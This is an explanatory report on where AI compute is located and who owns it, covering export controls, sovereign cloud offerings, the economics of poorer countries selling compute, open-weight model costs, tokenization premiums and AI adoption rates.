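The 2023 census found a cloud region in France with A100 GPUs, so France could host AI training. French planning, tax and energy law applies to everything on site there, and French residents live with the data centres' demand for power, water and land, whoever owns them.

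Amazon, Microsoft and Google run cloud regions in France, as does the French company OVHcloud. The French model developer Mistral has raised $830 million in debt for its own data centre outside Paris, according to theCUBE Research, and no American bank took part.

Mistral's data centre will use 13,800 Nvidia accelerators. If the US government stopped Nvidia from selling to France, Mistral could keep running the chips it had, but would struggle to replace them or add more. Taiwan could also interrupt the supply.

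According to the researchers, quoted in ITPro, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries combine local data centres with local owners. The number is smaller still if the chips must also be domestic. Chinese companies use Nvidia chips in 16 of their 19 regions abroad. Even the United States depends on chip factories in Taiwan, which depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML.

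*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 built or planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, including projects not run by the big cloud providers. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total investment value. Among projects reported to involve AI, the American share of value was 56%. Projects operated by Chinese companies made up 5% of the total value, which is probably an underestimate because China publishes little information.

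The operator is unidentified for 36% of the value. If American companies had the same share of this portion as of the rest, their total would be 75%. Their actual total is probably lower, since reporters almost always mention Amazon or Microsoft when either is involved. The sample may also overstate the American share, because the researchers' standard search specifically included "partnerships with large companies".

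### What the census misses

The censuses show whether a region offers a type of chip but not how many it has, so a region with 50 A100s counts the same as one with 50,000. The cloud companies treat the numbers as highly confidential, and none of the ten experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed would or could give any. The experts agreed that American regions probably had more chips of each type than regions elsewhere.

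The United States has 20% of the accelerator regions in the 2025 census, but Richardson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that it has 54% of the world's compute capacity of all kinds. According to the World Bank, high-income countries had 77% of data-centre capacity, measured in megawatts, in June 2025. Upper-middle-income countries had 18%, lower-middle-income countries, where more than a third of the world's people live, had 5%, and low-income countries had less than 0.1%. The World Bank's figures count only facilities that rent space to other companies.

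The census's other large gap is private data centres where companies train their own models, such as Colossus and Meta's sites. In *The geography of AI compute*, the OECD defends the focus on public clouds, arguing that universities and small companies can use them and outsiders can measure them. The census is therefore a reasonable guide to where a start-up can rent a chip, but a poor guide to where companies build the most advanced models.

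Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates chip ownership from company accounts and analysts' reports. It converts every chip into H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as powerful as an H100 counts as two. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that five American companies own 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at about 5 million. According to longform.social, Epoch's figures for the others are just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle.

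The nine providers in the 2025 census do not include Meta and Oracle, which together own about 16% of the world's AI compute. Google's own chips, which the 2023 census left out, make up almost another 20%. For comparison, Mistral's 13,800 chips are equivalent to perhaps 35,000 H100s, or 0.2% of the total.

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from cloud companies rather than owning them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the combined compute of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at under 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than Google alone owned. Epoch's figures record the owner of a chip but not the country where it runs, and only the owners know both. Norway now requires data-centre operators to register and give basic details of their capacity and workloads. If more governments did the same, researchers wouldn't have to infer so much from price lists.

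### Export controls

The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia responded by designing two slower models for Chinese customers, which the government soon restricted too. The 2023 census found neither model, nor any H100s, in China's public clouds. This is good evidence that the cloud companies complied, but weaker evidence about China as a whole, because smuggled chips would probably go to private data centres, where, as one expert pointed out, fewer people would notice them.

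The controls also affect countries that are not US rivals. Kazakhstan waited a long time for the Nvidia chips in its first supercomputer. Kenya's president attended a state dinner at the White House in 2024, and some months later the Biden administration left Kenya off its list of countries with open access to chips. The Trump administration withdrew that system in May 2025 and made separate deals with Saudi Arabia and the UAE. An Emirati company had already promised to keep out Chinese technology in return for Nvidia chips and Microsoft's services. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department said it would consider sales of the H200, an improved H100, to China case by case. By then, access depended on individual licences and on what each government could offer Washington, which favours the Gulf states over Kenya.

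Export controls work best before chips are delivered. Once a chip is running in Malaysia, the US government can't easily take it back, although it can block replacements. Richardson and colleagues suggest that the government could regulate the use of installed chips through the American companies that operate them, for example by requiring those companies to check who is training which models.

In 2026 the US government applied export controls to finished models. Axon Partners Group's *The Sovereignty Paradox* reports that an order forced Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models, Fable and Mythos, for users worldwide. Anthropic has since released newer versions. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, people abroad worried mainly that Washington had a "kill switch". Having local data centres did not protect countries from the order, because it covered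 the models themselves.

### Legal demands and contract terms

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American investigators demand data from American companies wherever the companies store it. A US prosecutor who wants files that a German firm keeps on Microsoft's servers in Frankfurt can serve a warrant on Microsoft in the United States. Microsoft can challenge it in court, especially if complying would break European law, but it can't refuse just because the server is in Germany. China's National Intelligence Law may give Beijing similar power over Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. These laws cover access to data and don't by themselves let a government shut down a foreign customer's service.

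A cloud or AI company can cut off customers under its own terms of service. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit used them to store Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The same month, Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership from using its models, wherever those companies operate. The customers had no vote on these private companies' rules and little chance to appeal, though many people would approve of one or both decisions.

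### What "sovereign AI" products provide

Governments that want more independence can now buy products that promise it. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reviews what five American companies sell under the sovereignty label. Nvidia offers complete data centres called AI factories, often through a national telephone company, and the review found them in 25 countries. Sovereign AI reportedly brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue. OpenAI has 18 national partnerships, in which it adapts its models to local needs or helps to finance local data centres.

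Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell "sovereign clouds", which come in three main designs:

- **An ordinary cloud with extra controls.** The American company still owns and runs the data centre, but the customer can keep the encryption keys elsewhere. A warrant would then produce files that Microsoft can't read. The company remains subject to American law, and Microsoft and Amazon have in effect admitted this by promising to fight any order to suspend their European services.
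- **A cloud run by a local partner.** In France, S3NS runs Google's technology and belongs mostly to the French defence company Thales. This makes it much harder for American investigators to demand data, but S3NS still needs Google's software.
- **A disconnected cloud.** The customer runs the system on its own premises, cut off from the supplier's network and sometimes from the internet. It can continue through a dispute with the supplier, at least until it needs new chips or updates. Armies and intelligence agencies are the main buyers.

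Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that sovereign AI products often shift a government's dependence instead of ending it. A government that moves from Microsoft's cloud to an Nvidia AI factory depends less on Microsoft and more on Nvidia, and switching to another chipmaker would require rewriting a lot of code. OpenAI's partners can't inspect or modify its models. OpenAI shelved its British data-centre project, Stargate UK, on its own initiative, although the British government had made it part of its plans for sovereign AI.

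There is still a good case for some of these products, which keep public records in the country and give some local developers their first access to AI chips. For most countries the alternative is to rent the same American chips from further away, with less control. Cassava, a company founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, planned to spend $500 million on five African data centres with Nvidia chips. It expected to meet only 10–20% of the region's demand for AI, but a company like Qhala could then use a nearby server and work normal hours.

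Complete independence is an unrealistic standard for judging them, since even the United States doesn't meet it. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government works out where it depends on foreigners, uses several suppliers and makes sure it can switch between them. This is sensible advice for the EU or India, which are large enough to bargain, but a small country may get only one serious offer.

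The right product also depends on what a government fears. Using a local operator helps a great deal against foreign warrants, while using a local data center owned by Amazon helps very little. Neither is much use against losing access to chips, for which it would be better to buy spare hardware or use more than one chipmaker. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* argues that countries don't need a sovereign cloud to have sovereign AI, so some governments may be paying for the wrong protection.

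Under all of these arrangements, a data centre uses local electricity, land and often water. Hawkins and colleagues list this as a drawback of seeking sovereignty by hosting compute on national territory, and the people affected may have no part in the negotiations. In return for hosting, a government could ask for terms such as reserved computing time for local universities, published records of water and power use, and the right to keep the site running if the supplier leaves.

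## Can poorer countries with cheap power sell AI compute?

A country with more hydropower or gas than its own industries can use might host data centres and sell some of their compute abroad. Sending electricity to another continent is rarely practical, but sending the results of a computation costs almost nothing.

Lokshin's World Bank working paper *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (July 2026) tests this idea with what he describes as the first formal trade model of compute. In it, 85 countries can each produce a limited amount of compute, and buyers choose the cheapest offer after allowing for distance and distrust. Several developing countries are among the cheapest producers in the model, but they sell almost nothing to rich countries.

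### What an hour of compute costs

Lokshin's producers pay for electricity, hardware and the data-centre building. A simplified equation for the cost of running one accelerator for an hour is:

cost = (p × w × PUE) + (K × f + B × g) ÷ 8,760

- p is the price of electricity per kWh, and w is the power the accelerator draws, in kilowatts. Multiplying by the PUE adds the electricity for cooling and losses.
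- K is the price of the accelerator, including its share of the server and network.
- B is the accelerator's share of the cost of the building.
- f and g are capital recovery factors, which turn a purchase price into equal yearly payments, as a mortgage does. For a cost of capital r and a lifetime of n years, the factor is r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n).
- 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, so the equation assumes that the accelerator never stops.

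Epoch AI's cost model of a large American data centre uses capital recovery factors of 0.24 for servers and 0.13 for buildings, so $1,000 worth of servers costs $240 a year and $1,000 worth of building costs $130. The annual cost is higher for servers because they wear out or become obsolete much sooner.

Suppose an accelerator draws 1 kW in a building with a PUE of 1.2, so it needs 1.2 kWh an hour. If country B's electricity is 5 cents per kWh cheaper than country A's, an operator in B saves 6 cents an hour. But suppose also that lenders and investors want 17% a year in B and 7% in A. With round numbers of $40,000 for hardware that lasts five years and $12,000 for a building that lasts 20, the costs per hour are:

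| | Country A: 8-cent power, 7% finance | Country B: 3-cent power, 17% finance |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $1.11 | $1.43 |
| Building | $0.13 | $0.24 |
| Electricity | $0.10 | $0.04 |
| Total | $1.34 | $1.71 |

More expensive financing adds 43 cents an hour to B's costs, about seven times what B saves on power, and even free electricity wouldn't offset it.

Lokshin's estimate of the financing penalty is smaller but leads to the same conclusion. He estimates that a financing gap of 10 percentage points adds about $0.29 per GPU-hour, roughly four times the spread in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers, which implies a spread of about 7 cents. Hardware makes up about 90% of the unit cost he calculates and costs about the same everywhere, so total production costs differ by only 12–20% between countries.

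Other estimates give hardware a somewhat smaller share. Hardware is 83% of country A's costs in the example, and *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that it is about 80% of what companies spend on building and equipping a data centre. Electricity is a small share in all of these estimates. Epoch AI's inputs (8.34 cents per kWh, a PUE of 1.14 and 71% utilisation) imply a power bill of about $590,000 per megawatt each year, or 7% of a total of $8.5 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* attributes nearly all of the cost difference between China and the US to hardware and construction.

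### Delay and distrust as trade costs

Economists often model transport costs as if goods melted on the way like an iceberg, so an exporter has to ship slightly more than one tonne to deliver one. Lokshin applies this to network delay. If a slow connection makes an hour of compute 4% less useful, the customer in effect has to buy 1.04 hours. He makes this adjustment only for inference, because a training job can run for weeks without anyone waiting for an answer.

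Distrust works as a surcharge that depends on both the buyer and the seller. A German bank might worry that a foreign government would read its files, change the rules or cut off the power, and it would accept a distant offer only at a discount. Lokshin calls this a sovereignty premium. In simplified form, the price a buyer compares is:

delivered price = production cost × delay factor × (1 + trust surcharge)

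Suppose a foreign producer's cost is $1.30 an hour, the buyer could get the same compute at home for $1.50, and the surcharge is 14%. Training abroad then costs $1.48, only 2 cents less than at home, so the surcharge removes most of the producer's 13% cost advantage, which is large for this market. For inference, a 4% delay cost raises the total to $1.54, so the buyer chooses the domestic supplier.

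Once Lokshin adds these surcharges, nearly all of developing countries' potential exports to OECD buyers disappear. *The Economics of Cloud Infrastructure* (Charlita De Freitas, Kerf and colleagues, 2026), another World Bank paper, also concludes that institutions and risk shape which countries specialise in cloud services.

### Why Kyrgyzstan has 5 MW

Kyrgyzstan, the cheapest producer in the model, has 5 MW of data-centre capacity, enough for about 4,000 of the accelerators in the example. It receives almost no foreign investment in data centres. Malaysia, India and Brazil receive the most of any developing countries, although they rank in the middle on cost.

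Lokshin attributes this pattern to obstacles that low-cost producers generally face. A local company would pay much more for capital than Microsoft does, and customers in rich countries would want a discount for relying on Kyrgyz courts and regulators. If the whole advantage is worth a few cents an hour, even a mild version of either problem could cancel it.

The country's power supply is probably another reason. Kyrgyzstan gets most of its electricity from hydropower and imports power in winter, when rivers are low and people need heating. A 100 MW data centre running at full load would add about 5% to national consumption, and in January much of that extra power might have to come from abroad at a higher price. The model limits how much each country can produce, but Lokshin estimated the limits for national grids from electricity consumption and population (*Reproducibility package for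 Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, 2026). Those figures can't show whether a grid has power to spare on a winter evening.

### Which assumptions drive the result

The financing penalty applies to local companies. A hyperscaler that built in Kyrgyzstan could raise money at close to its usual rate, although its investors might want a higher return for the risk. The penalty therefore explains who owns data centres in poorer countries better than it explains why there are so few. It also gives a government that wants data centres soon a strong reason to invite a foreign owner, which may help explain why the Oxford censuses found so many countries hosting foreign-owned compute.

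Cheaper finance could therefore do more for local ownership than cheaper power. In the example, a development bank's guarantee that lowered the cost of capital in country B from 17% to 12% would save 16 cents an hour on the hardware alone, more than twice the difference in electricity costs among Lokshin's 20 cheapest producers.

The trust surcharge is harder to check because Lokshin's published inputs include World Bank rankings of countries' rule of law and regulation, but no record of what buyers have paid to avoid a country they distrust. Its size therefore has to come from judgement or other research. Because production costs are so similar across countries, a modest change in the surcharge could decide whether a country exports a lot or nothing. The finding that small frictions can cancel the advantage of cheap power is fairly secure, but forecasts for particular countries are much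 less so.

Lokshin calls the main obstacle a lack of "institutional credibility", which some poorer countries could at least partly overcome by improving their institutions. But he also says exporters need geopolitical alignment with buyers, and a government can't achieve that by reforming its courts. Even Kenya's good relations with Washington didn't get it open access to chips.

Alignment can also help a country that the West distrusts. *Russia turning Siberia into an AI computing hub* (Aris, 2026) reports that Siberian data centres with cheap hydropower have attracted Chinese technology companies. This supports Lokshin's decision to make the surcharge depend on both countries, and it shows that sellers can also find buyers outside the OECD.

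The assumption that hardware costs the same everywhere holds only where companies can buy it freely. Under export controls, a country may have to use worse chips, pay smugglers or wait. For such a country, the real spread in costs is much wider than 12–20%.

### A rival explanation: how fast the power arrives

In a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the lifetime value of a 100 MW data centre in ten countries. They found that delay is the main problem and that electricity prices matter less than people think. Each year of delay would cost an American project about $550 million, or 5.5% of its value, compared with $441 million if electricity prices doubled and $338 million if the project lost typical state tax breaks.

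India came fifth of the ten countries in their ranking. Its construction costs are low, but projects take a long time. The company Colt needed six years after buying land in Mumbai to open a 100 MW site there. If Indian projects were a year faster, the country would rise to second place, behind the United Arab Emirates. India is the only one of the ten that is clearly a developing country, so the ranking is weak evidence about Kyrgyzstan. But it is more encouraging for poorer countries than Lokshin's argument, since a government can speed up grid connections sooner than it can acquire a reputation for stable rules.

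The two models are compatible, because an obstacle that looks minor in Lokshin's percentages can cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars on a $10 billion project.

Building quickly can also harm people nearby, as with xAI's unpermitted turbines in Southaven. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest reserving fast approval for projects that meet conditions such as using clean energy or paying for grid improvements. That is reasonable if a regulator checks the conditions, but without those checks the neighbours bear the harm from faster building.

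### Training and inference

In Lokshin's model, training is the easier service to export because delay adds nothing to its cost. But training may require more trust in practice, because a developer that trains a model abroad has to put the unfinished model and its training data on someone else's machines. A theft could cost the developer far more than the few cents an hour it saved by training there.

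The task determines how close inference needs to be to its users. Bishkek, the Kyrgyz capital, is roughly 5,000 km from Frankfurt, and light takes at least 50 milliseconds to travel that distance and back through optical fibre. Someone who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer wouldn't notice the delay, but a voice assistant that needs many quick exchanges might feel slow.

A poorer country might therefore do better by selling compute to its neighbours. They are closer and may trust it more than a German bank would, and their nearest alternative may be a server on another continent. But the neighbours are often poor too, so the market is small.

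### Subsidies, pollution and water

Lokshin corrects for electricity subsidies, which can make a country look like a cheap producer when its taxpayers are covering part of the cost. Suppose power costs 5 cents per kWh to supply and the state sells it for 2 cents. A 100 MW data centre running all year would then receive a subsidy of about $26 million. If it exported its compute, most of that subsidy would go to foreign customers.

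His inputs contain no data on water or pollution. A carbon charge could change the ranking of producers. At the 0.43 kg per kWh implied by the GPT-3 estimates, the accelerator in the example causes about half a kilogram of emissions an hour. A charge of $100 per tonne would add about 5 cents an hour, which is close to the full difference in electricity cost among the 20 cheapest producers. It would favor countries with hydropower, including Kyrgyzstan, over those that burn gas or coal. The charge would still be much smaller than the financing penalty.

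Water would hardly change the ranking at normal prices, because data centres pay so little for it. ChinaTalk describes both electricity and water as negligible in a data centre's costs. If water is such a small expense, a higher tariff won't persuade an operator to use less, and a regulator would have to set a limit to protect people who share a well with a data centre.

*Moving bits instead of watts* (2026), a siting study, finds that if computation moved towards cheap energy, Canada, the Nordic countries, the Arabian Peninsula and Latin America would together host most of the relocated capacity. Three of those four regions are mostly rich, so cheap power and land are not a special advantage of poor countries. A Kyrgyz exporter would have to compete with Norway, which has hydropower and much cheaper finance.

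### How much of the money stays in the country

If 80–90% of the cost of compute is imported hardware, most of the revenue from selling compute goes abroad to pay for that hardware. In country A, electricity and the building together account for only 23 cents of every $1.34 in costs, and some of the building's equipment is also imported. Any profit stays in the country if the owner is local, but under a foreign owner the host country gets mainly electricity payments, taxes, construction work and a few permanent jobs.

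Stargate Argentina is one such proposal. OpenAI and Sur Energy, an Argentine company, signed a letter of intent in October 2025 for a data centre in Patagonia. It would cost $25 billion and have a capacity of 500 MW, according to Cawley's *OpenAI targets Argentina's freezing Patagonia* (2026). That is about a third of the capacity of all Latin America's data centres in mid-2026, which LatinAmerican Post's *Latin America's Data Center Gold Rush Tests Water, Power, Sovereignty* (2026) puts at about 1,450 MW.

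The tax terms would come from RIGI, Argentina's incentive law for large investments. It sets corporate income tax at 25%, compared with a normal top rate of 35%, and exempts imported equipment from duties. If 80% of the $25 billion went on imported data-centre hardware, the exemption would save $200 million for each percentage point of duty otherwise charged.

RIGI also guarantees investors stable tax rules for 30 years and lets them take disputes to international arbitration. In Lokshin's terms, Argentina is trying to reduce its trust surcharge, which is probably high after decades of defaults and currency controls. But investors can rely on the rules only because later governments can't easily change them. If data centres became very profitable and a future government wanted to tax them more heavily, it would have to exempt this one until the 2050s or pay compensation.

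The project would create few permanent jobs for Argentines, because large data centres usually employ between a few dozen and a few hundred people once construction ends. If it employed 300 people, the investment would be more than $80 million per job.

A year after the letter of intent, the project had apparently made little progress. The headline of AgendAR's *La IA y la Argentina* (2026), published on 6 October, sums up Argentina's progress on AI as a year of "carta de intención" (letter of intent). Investors remain interested in Patagonia for its cool climate, open land, renewable energy and shale gas, according to The Star's *Tech companies look to Argentina’s windswept Patagonia to build massive data centers* (2026). If wind and shale gas cost the same, the choice between them would have little effect on a Patagonian data centre's place in Lokshin's ranking, but it would matter a great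 deal to people living near the wells.

Google's plans in India are firmer. Lokshin reports that the company has committed $15 billion, and it has chosen the port city of Visakhapatnam for its main site. India's 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell to customers abroad from Indian data centres. This directly encourages them to export compute, but India gives up much of the tax on the sales that Lokshin's model is about.

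India's enormous number of internet users gives it an advantage that neither Argentina nor Kyrgyzstan can match. Google can fill an Indian data centre with local demand even if no foreign customer trusts it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that a 5% rise in revenue increases a data centre's value by about 8.5%, more than a year's head start does. A large home market is probably a better reason to build than cheap power.

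### Build data centres or pay for people to use AI?

The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, published in November 2026, argues that governments with limited money should spend it on helping people use AI that runs elsewhere rather than on data centres. Many developing countries already have high public debt, and they often measure the full cost of AI industrial policies poorly. The think tank advises them to improve governance and make it easier for businesses to use AI productively.

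Advocates of domestic capacity reply that a country that only rents compute is vulnerable. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a foreign supplier could raise prices or cut off access in a crisis. A government has more power over a company with a data center on its territory, since it can tax the company, inspect the site and require it to work with local partners. They also worry that if AI moves income from workers to companies, a country that hosts none of those companies could lose income tax revenue and get nothing in return.

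That last argument is weaker when the host gives up the tax revenue, as Argentina and India partly would. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also advise governments not to spend scarce public money on subsidies for such a profitable industry. They therefore agree with the Center for Global Development about subsidies, and disagree mainly about how hard a government should try to attract data centres by other means.

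The case for public computing is stronger where researchers have almost no computing power. High-income countries have 97% of the capacity of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, according to the World Bank's *Compute*. Foreign data centres won't necessarily help a university in a poor country, because the university would still have to pay commercial prices in foreign currency.

Whether a government should buy chips or rent them depends largely on how much people would use them. At the prices in the earlier example, $50 million would buy about 960 accelerators and a building for them. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour, the same money would buy 20 million accelerator-hours. If researchers and companies used the government's chips around the clock, owning would become cheaper after about two and a half years. If they used them a quarter of the time, it would take almost ten years,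 and the chips would probably be obsolete after five.

Few small countries have enough AI developers to keep a thousand accelerators busy. The rest could share a facility with their neighbours, or rent compute until they know what the demand is. Renting also leaves money for the things that make AI useful, such as local-language data and staff training. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) similarly recommends that countries first adopt existing tools, then adapt them to local needs, and then build more of their own. It favours "small AI", meaning cheap tools that work over text messages or basic phones, and warns that importing tools is not enough.

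I think this order is right for most poorer countries, partly because the reforms that help people use AI are also the ones Lokshin's exporters lack. Reliable power and enforceable data rules help a Kyrgyz hospital even if no German bank ever rents a Kyrgyz server, whereas a tax break for a data centre helps only if a company builds one. If a foreign company wants to build anyway and will pay the full cost of its power and water, a government has little reason to refuse, but it shouldn't expect to earn much from exporting compute.

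## Open-weight models and the cost of creative tools outside rich countries

Most people in poorer countries who use generative AI rely on models built by others and run on computers they don't own, so an illustrator in Nairobi or a subtitler in Dhaka depends on the owners' terms. Developers of open-weight models give up part of this control by letting anyone with suitable hardware download the trained parameters and run them under a licence. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models.

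### How companies control access

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the parameters of their best models private and sell access over the internet, which lets them choose the countries they serve. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran, for example. Rich countries sometimes miss out too. When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024, it left out the European Union and the UK.

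Price matters most where incomes are low. A standard ChatGPT subscription costs $20 a month in the United States. The table compares that price with the World Bank's estimates of national income per person in 2024.

| | Income per person per month | Share needed for a $20 subscription |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about $7,000 | 0.3% |
| India | about $220 | 9% |
| Madagascar | about $45 | 44% |

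An American would have to pay about $640 a month to give up the same share of income as the average Indian. National income per person is only a rough guide to what people can spend, and a graphic designer in Antananarivo probably earns more than the national average. But even if she earned three times that average, the subscription would take about 15% of her income. She might also need an international bank card, since many American services ask for one.

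Companies can change these terms quickly, as they did in India, where for a while many people had better terms than Americans. In August 2025 OpenAI launched a cheaper plan there for 399 rupees (about $4.60) a month and let people pay through UPI, the country's instant-payment system. In November it made the plan free for a year. Google gave customers of the telephone company Jio 18 months of its paid plan, and the AI search company Perplexity made a similar offer through Airtel, Jio's rival.

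These offers benefit the people who get them, but they are also a way for companies to win customers in a country with hundreds of millions of internet users. Madagascar has about 30 million people, most of them offline, so companies have much less reason to make such an offer there. The first of OpenAI's free year-long subscriptions were due to end in November 2026.

Prices are also falling for developers, who usually pay by the amount of text a model processes. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, fell about 60-fold in 45 months.

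### How good the Chinese models are

The best open models reach a given score two to five months after the best closed ones, according to *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese summary of a survey by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Mozilla puts the delay at about four months.

The most popular text models on Hugging Face include Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and DeepSeek. Developers have published more than 170,000 models based on Qwen. On one software engineering test, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, each solved 69% of the tasks, compared with 70% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the leading model.

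In that test, GLM-5.3 cost an average of $3.99 per task, about 70% less than Fable 5 at $13.41. The gap in list prices is larger. GLM-5.2, an earlier version, cost $4.40 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or piece of a word), less than a tenth of Fable 5's $50. The cost of a finished task is the better comparison because models can use very different numbers of tokens on the same job.

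The open models lag further behind in some areas. In a test of scientific work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Most of the open models scored below 10%. Mozilla also reports a test in which models had to find several facts scattered through a very long text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. A novelist checking a long manuscript for contradictions would notice that difference, but someone drafting captions probably wouldn't.

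Chinese companies have also released important open models for images and video. In 2025 Alibaba published the image generator Qwen-Image and the video generator Wan 2.1 under the Apache licence, which lets people use and modify a model commercially for free. More than 80% of Chinese models with over 20 billion parameters have fairly permissive licences, according to 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026).

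The exceptions don't always disadvantage poorer countries. The licence for Tencent's video generator HunyuanVideo doesn't cover the European Union, the UK or South Korea, so a studio in Kenya may use a model that one in Germany may not.

### What it takes to run one

A free model still needs a computer with enough memory. The larger version of Wan 2.1 has 14 billion parameters, which take up 28 GB at the usual two bytes each, not counting working memory. Most gaming graphics cards have less memory than that.

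Users can shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely, which usually lowers the quality of its output somewhat. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 14 billion parameters takes up 7 GB.

| | Parameters | Memory at two bytes each | Memory at half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1, small version | 1.3 billion | 2.6 GB | 0.65 GB |
| Wan 2.1, large version | 14 billion | 28 GB | 7 GB |
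| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Largest Chinese open model reported by August 2026 | 2.78 trillion | 5,560 GB | 1,390 GB |

A model can need more memory for its working space than for its parameters. Alibaba said that the small version of Wan 2.1 needed about 8 GB of memory in total, three times as much as its parameters take up.

Even when compressed, the largest model would need 18 accelerators with 80 GB each. At $40,000 each, the price used earlier to compare countries' costs, these would cost $720,000. Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top model on a general index of ability, and the best for a single graphics card scored 23 points below. A university or company can therefore get much more out of open weights than a person with a home computer can.

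People without the hardware can rent it. Suppose a filmmaker rents an accelerator for $2.50 an hour and needs ten minutes to generate each short clip. A film with 60 shots and five attempts at each would take 50 hours and cost $125. That is very little for a studio but almost three months' average income in Madagascar. The filmmaker would also need a payment card that the rental company accepts.

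### Why some languages cost more

Before a text model reads a sentence, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. Developers usually build the tokenizer in four steps:

1. They collect a large sample of text, much of it in English.
2. The program breaks the text into bytes. An English letter takes one byte and a Bengali character takes three.
3. It finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often and merges it into one new piece.
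4. It repeats this until it has a fixed number of pieces, often 100,000 or more.

Common English words are single tokens because their letters occur together so often in the text used to build the tokenizer. In languages that are rarer in that text, fewer letter sequences are merged, so words are split into several tokens. A developer who pays per token therefore pays more for the same sentence in one of those languages.

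Researchers call this the tokenization premium:

premium = tokens needed in the language ÷ tokens needed in English for the same content

The comparison requires texts that mean the same thing, so *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) uses 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages.

In August 2026, *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* reported that every non-English language tested needed more tokens than English, with every tokenizer. Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English with OpenAI's GPT-4o, but about 4.5 times as many with two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and one from Mistral.

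This reduces the saving from open models. A script that takes 10,000 tokens in English would take 15,600 in Bengali with GPT-4o and 45,000 with Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5's price per token would have to be almost two thirds lower than GPT-4o's for the Bengali script to cost the same. At a tenth of the price per token, Qwen2.5 would be about 3.5 times cheaper. The extra tokens also fill up the model's memory, which is a problem for someone running it on a small computer. All three models are from 2024, so the exact ratios may not hold for newer ones.

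A language's script explains part of its premium. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that, among languages with few speakers, those in Latin script had low premiums and those in other scripts had high ones. The premium for Tamasheq, a Tuareg language, fell sharply when the researchers converted the text from Tifinagh to Latin script. But Yoruba uses Latin script and had the highest GPT-4o premium in the August measurements. Its accent marks and its rarity in training data may contribute.

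Shan, a language of Myanmar, had the most extreme result. It needed 19 times as many tokens as English with the tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3, but fewer than half as many as English with an older multilingual model from Google. The second figure may be too low, because some tokenizers replace any word they can't break down with a single "unknown" marker. Câmara found that this made one model's counts misleadingly low.

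Speakers of rich countries' languages also pay more. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) measures the extra cost of using French and tests a tokenizer designed to reduce it. A developer could build a similar tokenizer for Bengali or Yoruba, but would be less likely to recover the cost from customers.

For creative work, the premium matters mainly to people who process a lot of text, such as translators and screenwriters. An image prompt is only a few sentences long, and image services commonly charge by the image. Someone who writes image prompts in Yoruba is more likely to have trouble with the model misunderstanding them than with the price.

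### Who uses AI

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product during a given period. It starts with data its own software collects, then adjusts for differences in devices, internet access and population.

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
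| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |

The 2025 figures are from Microsoft (2026), and the early 2026 figures are from Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). The latest figures are from *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家.

Microsoft says the gap in AI use between North and South is widening, and it did grow from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points in about a year. But use grew at nearly the same rate in both groups, by 26% in the North and 24% in the South, so the South fell only slightly further behind in relative terms. People in the North were about 1.75 times as likely as people in the South to use AI at the start of the period and 1.78 times as likely at the end.

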